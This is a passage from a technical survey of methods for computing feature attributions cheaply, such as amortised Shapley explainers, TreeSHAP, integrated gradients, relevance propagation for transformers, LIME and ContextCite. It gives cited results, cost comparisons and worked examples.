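The methods so far start from scratch with each new input. A company that explains a sentiment classifier's predictions on a million reviews must run a million separate estimates, even if "terrible" lowers the rating in nearly every review that contains it. Amortisation exploits such regularities by training a second network, the *explainer*, to take an input and return a score for every player in one forward pass. Each new explanation then takes about as much computation as one evaluation of the original model, or less if the explainer is small.

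The explainer can learn from Shapley values that the user has estimated in advance, or directly from the model's outputs on masked inputs.

### Learning from precomputed scores

In *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023) turned to amortisation because sampled scores varied so much from run to run. They explained a version of BERT, a small language model, that classifies Yelp reviews as positive or negative. When KernelSHAP used 200 coalitions per review, two runs with different random seeds shared on average only about one of their top five tokens. With 2,000 coalitions, they shared between two and three on average.

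The regression for a 200-token review has 199 free scores, so 200 coalitions barely determine them. Yang and colleagues add that a single phrase can decide a text's label, and a small sample may contain few coalitions that keep the phrase whole. They found that rankings were already much less stable at 20 tokens and became even less stable as texts got longer.

For training labels, Yang and colleagues used permutation sampling with 25 orders, which was steadier. The explainer is another BERT model with an added layer that turns its internal vector for each token into a score. Training minimises the squared difference between these scores and the labels. They labelled 25,000 Yelp reviews and used 9,815 existing explanations for MNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another. About 5,000 labelled reviews were enough for good performance on Yelp.

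The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means identical rankings. The reference is permutation sampling with 25 orders, so the figures in its own row compare separate runs of that method.

| Method | Two runs, Yelp | With reference, Yelp | With reference, MNLI | Time per review, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 200 coalitions | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 3.5 s |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 coalitions | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 33 s |
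| KernelSHAP, 8,000 coalitions | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 123 s |
| Permutation sampling, 3 orders | – | 0.60 | 0.47 | – |
| Permutation sampling, 25 orders | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 184 s |
| Trained explainer | 1 | 0.61 | 0.42 | under 0.05 s |

Yang and colleagues report a speedup of up to 60 times over KernelSHAP with 200 coalitions, and their explainer was also more accurate on both data sets. It was more accurate than KernelSHAP with 2,000 coalitions on Yelp, but not on MNLI. Permutation sampling was about as accurate as the explainer with only three orders on Yelp and two on MNLI (0.41). Three orders would still take about 22 seconds per review if time is proportional to the number of orders.

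A trained explainer always returns the same scores for the same input, which is why the table lists a 1. Its errors repeat too, so this consistency doesn't make the scores accurate. Some of the randomness has moved into training, since explainers trained on the same Yelp data from different random starts gave rankings with a correlation of 0.76.

### Learning without labels

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, avoid the labelling stage. FastSHAP minimises KernelSHAP's weighted squared error averaged over a whole data set, and what it adjusts is the weights of the explainer rather than the scores for one input. The loss is

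$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\Bigl[\bigl(v_{x,y}(S) - v_{x,y}(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i(x,y;\theta)\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

$\theta$ is the explainer's weights, and $\phi_i(x,y;\theta)$ is its score for player $i$'s effect on the probability of class $y$ for input $x$. The averages are over inputs from the data, classes drawn uniformly, and coalitions drawn with probability proportional to the Shapley kernel. For each input, the scores that minimise this error and add up to the right total are the exact Shapley values. A sufficiently flexible explainer with enough data and perfect training would therefore output exact Shapley values, even though training doesn't use them as targets.

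Training repeats five steps:

1. Pick an input $x$ and a class $y$.
2. Run the explainer to get a score for each player.
3. Adjust the scores so that they add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$.
4. Draw a coalition $S$ and evaluate $v(S)$.
5. Compare $v(S) - v(\varnothing)$ with the sum of the scores of the players in $S$, and change the explainer's weights slightly to reduce the squared difference.

In "not bad film", sampling the coalition "not" moves that word's score towards −1. Sampling its complement, "bad film", moves the sum of the other two scores towards −4. Since all three scores must add up to 2, this moves the score for "not" towards 6. Over many small updates, the score settles near 2.5, the Shapley value. Jethani and colleagues sample coalitions in such complementary pairs, using 32 to 64 per input on tabular data, and update on batches of inputs to reduce noise.

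Step 3 enforces the sum constraint by spreading any shortfall or excess equally:

$$\phi_i \leftarrow \phi_i + \frac{1}{n}\Bigl(v(N) - v(\varnothing) - \sum_{j}\phi_j\Bigr).$$

If the explainer predicts 2, −1 and 0 for the three words, the total is 1 too low, so each score rises by a third, to 2.33, −0.67 and 0.33. The total squared error falls from 0.5 to 0.17. Jethani and colleagues prove that this correction never moves the scores as a whole further from the true values, although a single score can get worse, as the one for "film" did. On census data, using the correction during and after training more than halved the average error. Adding a penalty for wrong totals to the loss didn't help. The image experiments used neither the correction nor the penalty, so those scores need not add up to the model's output.

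KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 model evaluations to match the accuracy of one FastSHAP prediction on three tabular data sets. Permutation sampling needed 200 to 500 when each sampled feature order was followed by its reverse.

### The masked surrogate

FastSHAP needs $v(S)$ for a huge number of masked inputs, and most models weren't trained on inputs with parts missing. Jethani and colleagues therefore train another network first, a masked surrogate $g$. Unlike the polynomials and trees of earlier sections, which approximate the value function for one input, $g$ is a full neural model that accepts masked copies of any input. Its training minimises

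$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(f(x)\,\|\,g(x_S)\bigr)\bigr],$$

where $f(x)$ is the original model's prediction for the complete input, $x_S$ is the masked copy, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The surrogate has to guess, from the visible part, what the original model would predict for the whole. The best possible guess is the average of $f$ over all inputs that share the visible part.

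This saves evaluations because the original model runs only once per training input, and each coalition takes one run of $g$ instead of an average over many fillers. It also handles broken text in a principled way, because $g$ was trained on fragments.

But this changes what the scores mean. If "film" appears mostly in positive reviews, hiding it changes what the surrogate infers about the rest of the text, so the word can get a score even if the original model ignores it. Jethani and colleagues say such scores reflect the information in a feature rather than how the model's formula uses it. To learn how the formula uses each feature, a user can train FastSHAP with another value function. On a bank marketing data set, FastSHAP worked about equally well with three different value functions.

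### Vision transformers

In *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, Covert, Kim and Lee (2022) apply FastSHAP's loss to transformers that split an image into 196 patches. Their method, ViT Shapley, removes a patch by preventing the model from attending to it. Without further training, this worked fairly well when fewer than a quarter of the patches were missing, but the predictions got worse as more were removed. They therefore fine-tuned the classifier on masked images, as FastSHAP does for its surrogate. The explainer also starts from an existing vision transformer, so it can reuse the visual features that model has learned.

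Their main theoretical result is a bound on the average error:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\bigl\|\hat\phi - \phi\bigr\|_2 \le \sqrt{2H_{n-1}\bigl(\mathcal{L}(\theta) - \mathcal{L}^*\bigr)}.$$

Here $\hat\phi$ contains the explainer's scores, $\phi$ contains the exact scores, and $\mathcal{L}^*$ is the loss the exact scores would have. $H_{n-1}$ is the sum $1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac{1}{n-1}$, about 5.9 for 196 patches. Lowering the loss tightens the bound, even though the exact scores are unknown. The bound is hard to compute in practice because interactions between patches make $\mathcal{L}^*$ greater than zero by an unknown amount.

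ViT Shapley was about as accurate as KernelSHAP with 120,000 evaluations. On X-ray images, Covert and colleagues removed patches in order of their scores and measured the area under the curve of the true class's probability, where lower is better. ViT Shapley scored 0.307, compared with 0.537 for the best competing method, a simple gradient, and 0.847 for a random order. The test favours ViT Shapley somewhat, because it removes patches with the same fine-tuned classifier that supplied the explainer's training signal. But ViT Shapley also performed best in a similar test of accuracy on a natural-image data set, which used a separately trained evaluation model.

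### Making the training cheaper

Labels don't have to be accurate. Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Amortization*, train explainers on rough estimates and show that random errors average out. If the labels $\tilde\phi(x)$ are unbiased, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\bigl\|\hat\phi(x) - \tilde\phi(x)\bigr\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl\|\hat\phi(x) - \phi(x)\bigr\|^2 + \text{label variance}.$$

The label variance doesn't depend on the explainer, so minimising the squared error against noisy labels also minimises it against the true values. Suppose many reviews contain "not bad" and each label comes from a single sampled order. The label for "not" is −1 in about half of the reviews and 6 in the rest. The prediction with the lowest squared error is the average, 2.5, which is the true Shapley value.

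Bias in the training labels doesn't average out. The explainer learned poorly when Covert and colleagues trained it on labels from SGD-Shapley, which has a known bias. KernelSHAP is also biased, but its bias shrinks as the sample grows, and it didn't cause this problem even with only 512 coalitions per image.

In experiments with images divided into 196 patches, the explainer's scores were much more accurate than the labels it was trained on. They were about as accurate as KernelSHAP with 10,000 to 40,000 coalitions, although the labels used roughly a tenth as many. Another comparison gave two methods the same amount of computation. One used 2,440 coalitions per image. The other used 2,257 per image to make the labels and the remaining computation to train the explainer, then replaced the labels with the explainer's predictions. The explainer had a lower error for every data set size from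 250 to 10,000 images. FastSHAP was about as accurate as the explainer for the same amount of computation.

FastSHAP did badly in Yang and colleagues' comparison, with correlations of only 0.18 on Yelp and 0.23 on MNLI. They attribute this to memory limits, which restricted them to 32 coalitions per text. The noise from using so few coalitions should partly average out over training, so their small batches may matter more. Their result is therefore only weak evidence that the method itself doesn't suit text.

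*LightningSHAP* (Napolitano and Cagliero, 2026) removes one of FastSHAP's two training stages. Its single network outputs the scores and predicts the class probabilities for a coalition from the sum of its members' scores. Training improves the predictions and the scores together. It took 25% to 61% less time than FastSHAP on eight tabular data sets, but about 50% more on the two smallest. On images, it took 30% less time for CIFAR-10 and 54% less for Imagenette.

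A sum of scores can't represent an interaction like the one in "not bad", so this method is cruder than the surrogate it replaces. LightningSHAP's error was still lower than FastSHAP's on all ten tabular data sets. Both were far less accurate than sampling. On census data, the average distance from the exact Shapley values was 0.048 for LightningSHAP, 0.087 for FastSHAP and 0.004 for permutation sampling.

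### When amortisation pays for itself

Suppose a user labels 5,000 examples with 2,000 evaluations each. That takes 10 million evaluations, or almost twelve days at 0.1 seconds per evaluation. Estimating scores directly with 2,000 evaluations per input would produce 5,000 explanations in the same time. Leaving aside the training itself, amortisation therefore starts to save computation after 5,000 new inputs. In general, the break-even point is

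$$\frac{M B_{\text{label}} + C_{\text{train}}}{B_{\text{direct}} - c},$$

where $M$ is the number of labelled examples, $B_{\text{label}}$ and $B_{\text{direct}}$ are the evaluations per label and per direct explanation, and $C_{\text{train}}$ and $c$ are the costs of training and running the explainer, expressed in evaluations.

$B_{\text{direct}}$ should be the number of evaluations a direct estimate needs to match the explainer's accuracy, which may differ from the number used for each label. If labels with 1,000 evaluations produce an explainer as accurate as a direct estimate with 10,000, roughly as in the experiments with noisy labels, then the break-even point for 5,000 labels is only 500 new inputs. On Yelp, by contrast, the labels used 25 orders, but a direct estimate with three orders matches the explainer's accuracy. The break-even point is therefore $5{,}000 \times 25/3$, or about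 41,700 reviews, even if 5,000 labels are enough for the explainer to reach its full accuracy.

The table applies the same calculation to published running times, which come from different hardware.

| Explainer and data | Time before first explanation | Direct method and time per input | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, Yelp | 255 hours of labelling | Permutation sampling with 3 orders, 22 s | 41,700 |
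| FastSHAP, Imagenette | 146 minutes of training | KernelSHAP, 65 s | 134 |
| FastSHAP, CIFAR-10 | 694 minutes of training | KernelSHAP, 27 s | 1,530 |
| LightningSHAP, census | 15 minutes of training | Permutation sampling, 0.015 s | 59,000 |

Only the Yelp row compares methods of equal accuracy. On the census data, sampling is also about twelve times as accurate as the explainer, so a user would need a strong reason to prefer the explainer even for more than 59,000 predictions. Amortisation suits image models best here because the direct estimate takes so long.

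The count of explanations starts again whenever the model changes, because the explainer has learned the old model's behaviour. Napolitano and Cagliero simulated daily retraining of an intrusion detector and its explainer. LightningSHAP reduced the cumulative computation by up to 70% compared with FastSHAP. But in the example with 5,000 labels, direct estimation would still have taken less computation if the model were updated after 3,000 explanations.

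### Errors on unfamiliar inputs

The bound for ViT Shapley limits only the average error. An average of 0.01 could mean an error of 1 on one input in a hundred and none on the rest, and the user can't tell which input that is. The normalisation step makes the scores add up exactly to the model's output even when they are wrong, so a correct total doesn't reveal the error. Sampling gives error bars, which the user can shrink by running more coalitions, but running the explainer again neither estimates the error nor reduces it.

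Unusual inputs are also often the ones that most need explaining. An explainer that has learned to highlight emotional words may do so even when the classifier relied on a restaurant's name to judge a particular review. The explanation would look plausible but would not reveal the classifier's fault.

Yang and colleagues tested their Yelp classifier and explainer on unfamiliar inputs, using sentences from film reviews. The explainer's correlation with the reference was about 0.50, compared with 0.61 on Yelp. KernelSHAP with 100 coalitions reached 0.46 and took about 90 times as long. Even so, Yang and colleagues advise against relying on explanations for a new domain without checking them.

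One remedy is to combine the explainer's prediction with a few real evaluations. Yang and colleagues treat the prediction as if it came from one sampled order and average it with the results from actual orders, which can pick up rare words that the explainer missed. On Yelp, this raised the correlation from 0.60 to 0.69 with three orders but only from 0.69 to 0.71 with five, so the prediction helps most when the sample is very small.

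### Why generated text is harder

There seems to be little published work on amortised Shapley explainers for generated text. The explainers above all predict scores for classifiers. Yang (2026) returns to the amortisation study in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, a thesis mostly about large language models, but still uses a BERT-based explainer to explain text classifiers. TokenShapley scores generated text quickly, but Xiao and colleagues achieve this with a nearest-neighbour formula rather than a trained explainer.

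One obstacle is the number of possible outputs. FastSHAP usually predicts scores for every class at once, which is easy with ten classes. For a 1,000-token prompt and a vocabulary of 100,000, it would have to output 100 million scores to explain a single next token. An explainer could instead take the prompt and the actual response as input and return one score per prompt token. FastSHAP's loss allows this if the value function is something like the log-probability of the response.

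*Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) makes a more basic objection, that Shapley values lack a well-founded theory for open-ended generation. The objection goes too far if the user has fixed a rule for turning responses into numbers, because Shapley values and their axioms still apply. But people disagree about which rule to use, and an explainer learns only one. If it has learned to predict effects on log-probability, a user who cares about whether the answer is correct has to train another.

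Training would also take a lot of computation. At the earlier figure of 0.12 seconds to score a 200-token response with a 7-billion-parameter model, computing 5,000 labels with 2,000 evaluations each would take two weeks. A masked surrogate could reduce the number of runs of the large model, but it would have to be a capable language model itself. Prompts to a general assistant also have much less in common with each other than restaurant reviews do, so 5,000 examples might not be enough. The most promising case is probably a narrow application that sends the same kind of prompt to an unchanging model many thousands of times.

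## Using gradients and model structure instead of masking

Someone who can see only a model's outputs has to use masked runs, but a user with access to the model itself can sometimes compute the effect of many coalitions at once. For decision trees, this gives exact Shapley values in a fraction of a second. Deep networks have no general exact shortcut, but a few backward passes can produce scores with some of the properties of Shapley values.

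### Exact Shapley values for decision trees

Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) introduced TreeSHAP in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* to explain models made of decision trees. Where a tree splits on a missing feature, TreeSHAP follows both branches and weights each by the share of the training data that took it.

In one example, a tree predicts a disease risk of 80 for a patient with both fever and cough and about 0 for everyone else, and each of its four leaves holds a quarter of the data. The expected prediction is 20 with no features known, 40 when one symptom is known to be present, and 80 when both are. Each symptom raises the prediction by 20 if it is added first and by 40 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, (20 + 40)/2 = 30.

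An older method credits each feature with the change in the expected prediction when the tree checks it. It considers only the order the tree uses, so it gives 20 to fever, which the tree checks first, and 40 to cough. If cough adds another 10 to the risk, with or without fever, and the tree checks cough first, cough's score falls to 25 even though the symptom now matters more, while its Shapley value rises to 35.

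TreeSHAP averages over all orders without listing the coalitions. Take a leaf with prediction $c$ whose path asks about $d$ different features. For each feature $j$ on the path, let $o_j$ be 1 if the input's own answers stay on the path and 0 if they leave it, and let $z_j$ be the share of the training data that stays on it. The leaf adds $c$ times a product to a coalition's value, with a factor $o_j$ for each feature present and $z_j$ for each one missing. Feature $i$'s Shapley value from this leaf is then

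$$c\,(o_i - z_i)\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\frac{k!\,(d-1-k)!}{d!}\,e_k,$$

where $e_k$ is the coefficient of $t^k$ in the polynomial $\prod_{j \neq i}(z_j + o_j t)$. It adds up the products for all coalitions that contain $k$ of the other features on the path. For fever, $e_0$ is ½ and $e_1$ is 1, which gives 80 × ½ × (¼ + ½) = 30.

A program can build the polynomial one feature at a time as it moves down the tree. For $T$ trees with at most $L$ leaves each and depth $D$, this takes $O(TLD^2)$ time, compared with $O(TL2^M)$ for direct calculation with $M$ features. Lundberg and colleagues explained a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10, with 100 features, in 0.08 seconds. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) reduces the running time to $O(TLD)$.

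These values are exact for TreeSHAP's own masking rule. TreeSHAP can also fill missing features from reference data, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the two rules give different scores when features are correlated. A third rule averages the predictions for all training examples that match the input on the known features. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) proves that computing exact scores under this rule is intractable in general, so no modified TreeSHAP can do it in polynomial time unless a standard conjecture of complexity theory is false.

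### Why neural networks have no general shortcut

Van den Broeck and colleagues also studied models with independent features, where SHAP replaces missing feature values with random draws. They showed that computing the scores is then exactly as hard as computing the model's average output over all inputs. One half of the proof uses SHAP's efficiency property, which says that the scores add up to the prediction minus the average output, so subtracting their sum from the prediction gives the average. For the other half, they compute averages under several altered sets of feature probabilities and solve linear equations to recover the scores.

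The average is easy to compute for linear regression and decision trees. For logistic regression and networks with sigmoid units (which map their input to a value between 0 and 1), computing it is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula. No polynomial-time algorithm is known for that counting problem.

Exact Shapley values are still hard to compute even with a fixed filler. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) proves this by building networks that compute the result of a weighted vote, where a motion passes if its supporters' votes reach a quota. Determining whether a voter can change the result in any coalition is a known hard problem, and the voter's exact Shapley value would solve it immediately.

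*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) shows that, for networks whose weights and activations take only two values, exact SHAP takes polynomial time if the width is fixed but remains hard if only the depth is fixed. This offers little help with large language models, whose layers are thousands of units wide. None of these results rules out good approximations, because they concern exact values in the worst case.

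One can also design a network so that its Shapley values are easy to compute. In HarsanyiNet (2023), each hidden unit responds only when every input in a particular group is present. A single forward pass therefore gives all the interactions, and dividing each one equally among its inputs produces exact Shapley values, as with the polynomial surrogates. Existing language models don't have such units, so explaining one this way would require training a new network to imitate it, and the scores would describe the imitation.

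### DeepSHAP

DeepSHAP passes credit backwards through an ordinary network. It builds on DeepLIFT, which compares the network's activations on the input with those on a baseline, such as an input with every word masked. For an operation with one input and one output, DeepLIFT's rescale rule uses the multiplier

$$m = \frac{\text{change in the operation's output}}{\text{change in its input}}.$$

In a linear step, the multiplier is the weight. DeepSHAP takes the product of the multipliers along each path from an input feature to the output, adds up these products, and multiplies the sum by the feature's difference from its baseline. It then averages the scores over a set of baselines.

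A network with one hidden unit can reproduce the "not bad film" example. Let $a$ and $b$ be 1 if "not" and "bad" are present and 0 otherwise, and let

$$f(a,b) = -a - 4b + 7\max(0,\; a + b - 1).$$

The hidden unit's input rises from −1 for the empty phrase to 1 for the full one, and its output rises from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is ½. The attributions are therefore −1 + 7 × ½ = 2.5 for "not" and −4 + 7 × ½ = −0.5 for "bad", which are the exact Shapley values.

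The match depends on the weights inside the unit. Replacing $a + b - 1$ with $2a + b - 2$ gives a network with the same output for every combination of words, but the unit's input now rises from −2 to 1, so the multiplier is ⅓. "Not" then gets −1 + 7 × ⅓ × 2 = 3.67 and "bad" gets −1.67. The total is still 2, but the two words no longer get equal shares of the interaction. A method based on masked runs would give both networks the same scores, because their outputs are identical.

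### Integrated and expected gradients

At the full phrase, the first network's gradient is 6 for "not" and 3 for "bad", which happen to equal the leave-one-out scores. The second network's gradient is 13 for "not" and 3 for "bad". The gradient at a single point doesn't measure the effect of removing a word completely.

Integrated gradients averages the slopes along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input $x$:

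$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

In the first network, the hidden unit is off for the first half of the line and on for the second, so the slope for "not" is −1 and then 6, which averages to 2.5. In the second network, the unit is on for only the last third, and the scores are 3.67 and −1.67, the same as with DeepSHAP.

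Integrated gradients is a case of the Aumann–Shapley value, which extends the Shapley value to games with infinitely many tiny players. Suppose each word is added in a thousand small steps, each treated as a separate player. If the steps for all the words are taken in random order, the words will be about equally far along at any moment, so the input moves almost straight from the baseline to the full phrase. As the steps shrink, the combined Shapley value of a word's steps approaches its integrated gradient. Unlike the ordinary Shapley value, the result depends on how the network behaves when words are only partly present.

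In a language model, each token enters as an embedding, so the user computes a score for every number in the embedding and adds up the scores. Most points on the line between the baseline and the input don't correspond to real words, so the gradients there may reveal little about how the model handles text. The user also has to choose the baseline. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that the common all-zero baseline may be a poor one, and that users normally have no correct scores to tune it against.

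Expected gradients, which the SHAP library implements as GradientSHAP, averages integrated gradients over baselines drawn from data. Each sample can use one random baseline and one random point on the line between that baseline and the input, so it needs only one gradient. The scores add up to the prediction minus the average prediction for the baselines, apart from sampling error.

### Relevance propagation in transformers

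Attention multiplies weights, which determine how much each token draws on the others, by value vectors, which carry the information. Both depend on the input, and DeepLIFT's rescale rule doesn't cover how to divide credit between them. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) has rules for this. It starts from the model's output score and divides it among the units of each earlier layer in turn, in proportion to what each unit contributed.

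CP-LRP treats the attention weights as constants and gives all the credit to the value vectors. AttnLRP, from Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), splits the credit equally between the weights and the value vectors, then passes the weights' half back through the softmax, which turns raw attention scores into weights.

Splitting a product's score equally between its two factors can make the scores depend on how a programmer wrote the calculation. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. For 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, computing 2 × 3 first gives the three factors scores of 6, 6 and 12, while computing 3 × 4 first gives 12, 6 and 6. With a baseline of zero, Shapley values and integrated gradients both give each factor 8, since the product is zero if any factor is missing.

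The table shows which of Shapley's axioms each method satisfies, with symmetry and the null-player axiom judged by the model's outputs on masked copies.

| Method | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null player | Additivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TreeSHAP, own masking rule | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSHAP | Yes, where its rules apply | No | No | For outputs of one network |
| Integrated gradients | Yes, with enough steps | No | No | Yes |
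| Expected gradients | On average | No | No | Yes |
| AttnLRP | No | No | No | For outputs of one network |

Integrated gradients satisfies weaker versions of the two axioms it fails. A feature that the function ignores everywhere, including at points between the baseline and the input, gets a score of zero. Two features that are interchangeable everywhere in the function get equal scores if they have the same value and the same baseline.

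AttnLRP's scores are designed to add up to the output itself, rather than to its difference from the output for an empty input. They do so only approximately, because the softmax and the network's constant terms absorb some of the credit. *Revisiting LRP* adds that existing versions of LRP for transformers ignore the encoding of token positions, which also keeps the scores from adding up to the output.

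### Computation, memory and access

The table counts each gradient as three forward passes and uses the earlier example of a 7-billion-parameter model, a 1,000-token prompt and 0.1 seconds per forward pass.

| Method | Equivalent forward passes | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Single gradient or AttnLRP | 3 | 0.3 s |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | 150 | 15 s |
| Leave-one-out | 1,001 | 100 s |
| Permutation sampling, 100 orders | about 100,000 | nearly 3 hours |

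A gradient method needs the same number of passes regardless of the number of tokens. At 10,000 tokens, integrated gradients takes about two and a half minutes, whereas permutation sampling takes more than eleven days. Counting three passes per gradient includes computing gradients for the model's weights, which an explanation doesn't need. Without them, 50 steps take closer to 100 forward passes.

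AttnLRP needs one forward and one backward pass, but its speed also depends on the implementation. Arras and colleagues' implementation modifies a few operations and then computes an ordinary gradient. It ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the original toolbox on two small models.

Masking can still take less computation when there are few players. With ten documents, leave-one-out takes 11 forward passes and a sample of 100 coalitions takes 100, while 50 steps of integrated gradients take the equivalent of 150, counting a backward pass as two forward passes. Masking also has an advantage when the user wants separate scores for every token of a response. One masked run returns all the response tokens' log-probabilities, but gradient methods need a separate backward pass for each token. For a 200-token response, 50 steps of integrated gradients would take the equivalent of 50 × (1 + 200 × 2), or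 about 20,000, forward passes, while leave-one-out with 1,000 players would still take 1,001.

Backward passes need more memory because the model must keep intermediate results that a forward pass could discard. Suppose a model has 32 layers and stores 16 vectors of 4,096 two-byte numbers per token in each layer. These take about 4 gigabytes for 1,000 tokens and 42 gigabytes for 10,000, compared with 14 gigabytes for the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model. Storing only some of these results and recomputing the others saves memory but adds roughly one forward pass per gradient.

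The user also needs the model's weights and a value function that has a gradient. The log-probability of a fixed response has one, but the similarity between two generated texts does not, because choosing each token is a discrete step.

### Agreement with masking on language models

You et al. compared several methods with leave-one-out scores on BERT, using SST, a set of film-review sentences, and IMDB, which has longer reviews. The first two columns of figures give the average correlation with leave-one-out. The last two come from a removal test, which measures the difference in the model's output between removing the lowest-scoring tokens first and removing the highest-scoring tokens first. A larger difference is better.

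| Method | Correlation, SST | Correlation, IMDB | Removal test, SST | Removal test, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 1 | 0.78 | 3.14 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |

Integrated gradients did badly on both measures. Its negative result on IMDB means that removing its lowest-scoring tokens first did more damage than removing its highest-scoring ones first. The set-up may partly explain this, since You and colleagues rescaled each set of scores to add up to one, which reverses every sign if the original total is negative.

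The two LRP methods agreed only weakly with leave-one-out on IMDB, but they did about twice as well as leave-one-out in the removal test. Long reviews often repeat an opinion, and leave-one-out underestimates repeated evidence. Low agreement with leave-one-out therefore doesn't prove that a score is wrong.

You et al. trace part of AttnLRP's disagreement to the softmax. When several raw attention scores are large but similar, the attention weights look nearly equal and small changes reveal little, even though removing a token could have a large effect. Treating the attention weights as constants helped most in the middle and later layers.

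Arras and colleagues tested larger models on subject-verb agreement. They explained why a model preferred a singular or plural verb, and checked whether the verb's subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens. The table gives the share of sentences where it was.

| Method | BERT base | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| LRP with constant attention | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
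| Size of the gradient | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Random scores | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The size of the gradient worked as well as AttnLRP on BERT but hardly better than chance on the Llama models. Multiplying the gradient by the input was close to chance on GPT-2 and not much better on Llama. A result on one model is therefore weak evidence about another, and Arras and colleagues could not explain the differences between model families. Their test also checks explanations against grammar rather than against masked runs. A model could choose the right verb partly from other words, and a method that correctly showed this would score lower.

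Neither study compares gradient scores with Shapley values on a large language model, and Arras and colleagues didn't test integrated gradients. Achtibat and colleagues report that AttnLRP was more faithful than other methods on models including Llama 2 and Mixtral 8x7B, but they developed AttnLRP themselves. A user who has the weights can compare gradient scores with masked scores on a few dozen prompts. If the two agree on which sentences matter, the user could select sentences with AttnLRP, much as AttriBoT does with a proxy model, and then compute the final scores from masked runs of the same model.

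## The same savings applied to LIME and influence functions

Like SHAP, LIME and influence functions became impractical on large models. LIME also needs many runs on masked inputs, and influence functions, which trace an output back to the training data, need calculations that grow much faster than the model. Researchers have made both usable with the same savings: smaller samples, sparse surrogates, stored results and stand-in models.

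### LIME's local fit

LIME's linear fit differs from KernelSHAP's in giving more weight to masked copies that resemble the original. For sampled coalitions $S_1, \dots, S_m$, it minimises

$$\sum_{j=1}^{m} \pi(S_j)\Bigl[v(S_j) - b - \sum_{i \in S_j} w_i\Bigr]^2 + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|,$$

where $w_i$ is the score of player $i$, $b$ is a constant, and $\pi(S)$ is larger the closer $S$ is to the full input. The last term is the LASSO penalty, which pushes small scores to exactly zero.

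The weights $\pi$ can change the scores greatly. For "not bad film", suppose only the full phrase and the three copies missing one word have nonzero weight. Without the penalty, the fit gives 6 for "not", 3 for "bad" and 0 for "film", which are the leave-one-out scores. If all eight coalitions count equally, it gives 2.5, −0.5 and 0.

One way to adapt LIME to generated text is to keep its local weighting and use few altered copies of the input, as MExGen's C-LIME does. Similarly, gSMILE, described in Dehghani's thesis *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (2025), weights each altered prompt by its closeness in meaning to the original. The thesis reports tests with 30 and 60 altered prompts. But one of its fidelity tests uses the prompt "What is the meaning of life?", whose six words form only 64 coalitions, so that test is weak evidence about long inputs.

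### ContextCite's sparse regression

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, drop the local weighting and rely on sparsity instead. They observed that a generated statement usually depends on only a few sentences of its context, even when the context is long. ContextCite works as follows:

1. Split the context into sentences, and keep the model's original response.
2. Draw 32 to 256 random coalitions, keeping each sentence with probability one half.
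3. For each coalition, compute the probability $p$ of the original response in one forward pass.
4. Convert $p$ to $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which can take any value, whereas a probability has to stay between 0 and 1.
5. Fit a linear function with the LASSO penalty and use its coefficients as the scores.

For a long response, $p$ is so small that step 4 gives almost the same value as the log-probability. The two values differ for short, confident answers. For example, if removing a sentence lowers $p$ from 0.99 to 0.9, the log-probability falls by 0.1 and the converted value falls by 2.4.

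In one of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' examples, ContextCite fitted 98 sentences with 32 evaluations, about a third of what ordinary regression would need. It uses sparse regression, for which the number of evaluations needed is known to grow in proportion to $k \log d$, where $d$ is the number of sentences and $k$ is the number that matter. Going from 100 sentences to 1,000 therefore takes only 50% more evaluations if $k$ stays the same.

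The 32 runs take about 32 times as much computation as producing the response, but they finish in less than 4 seconds at the earlier figure of 0.12 seconds per scored response. The same runs can also be used to explain any statement within the response.

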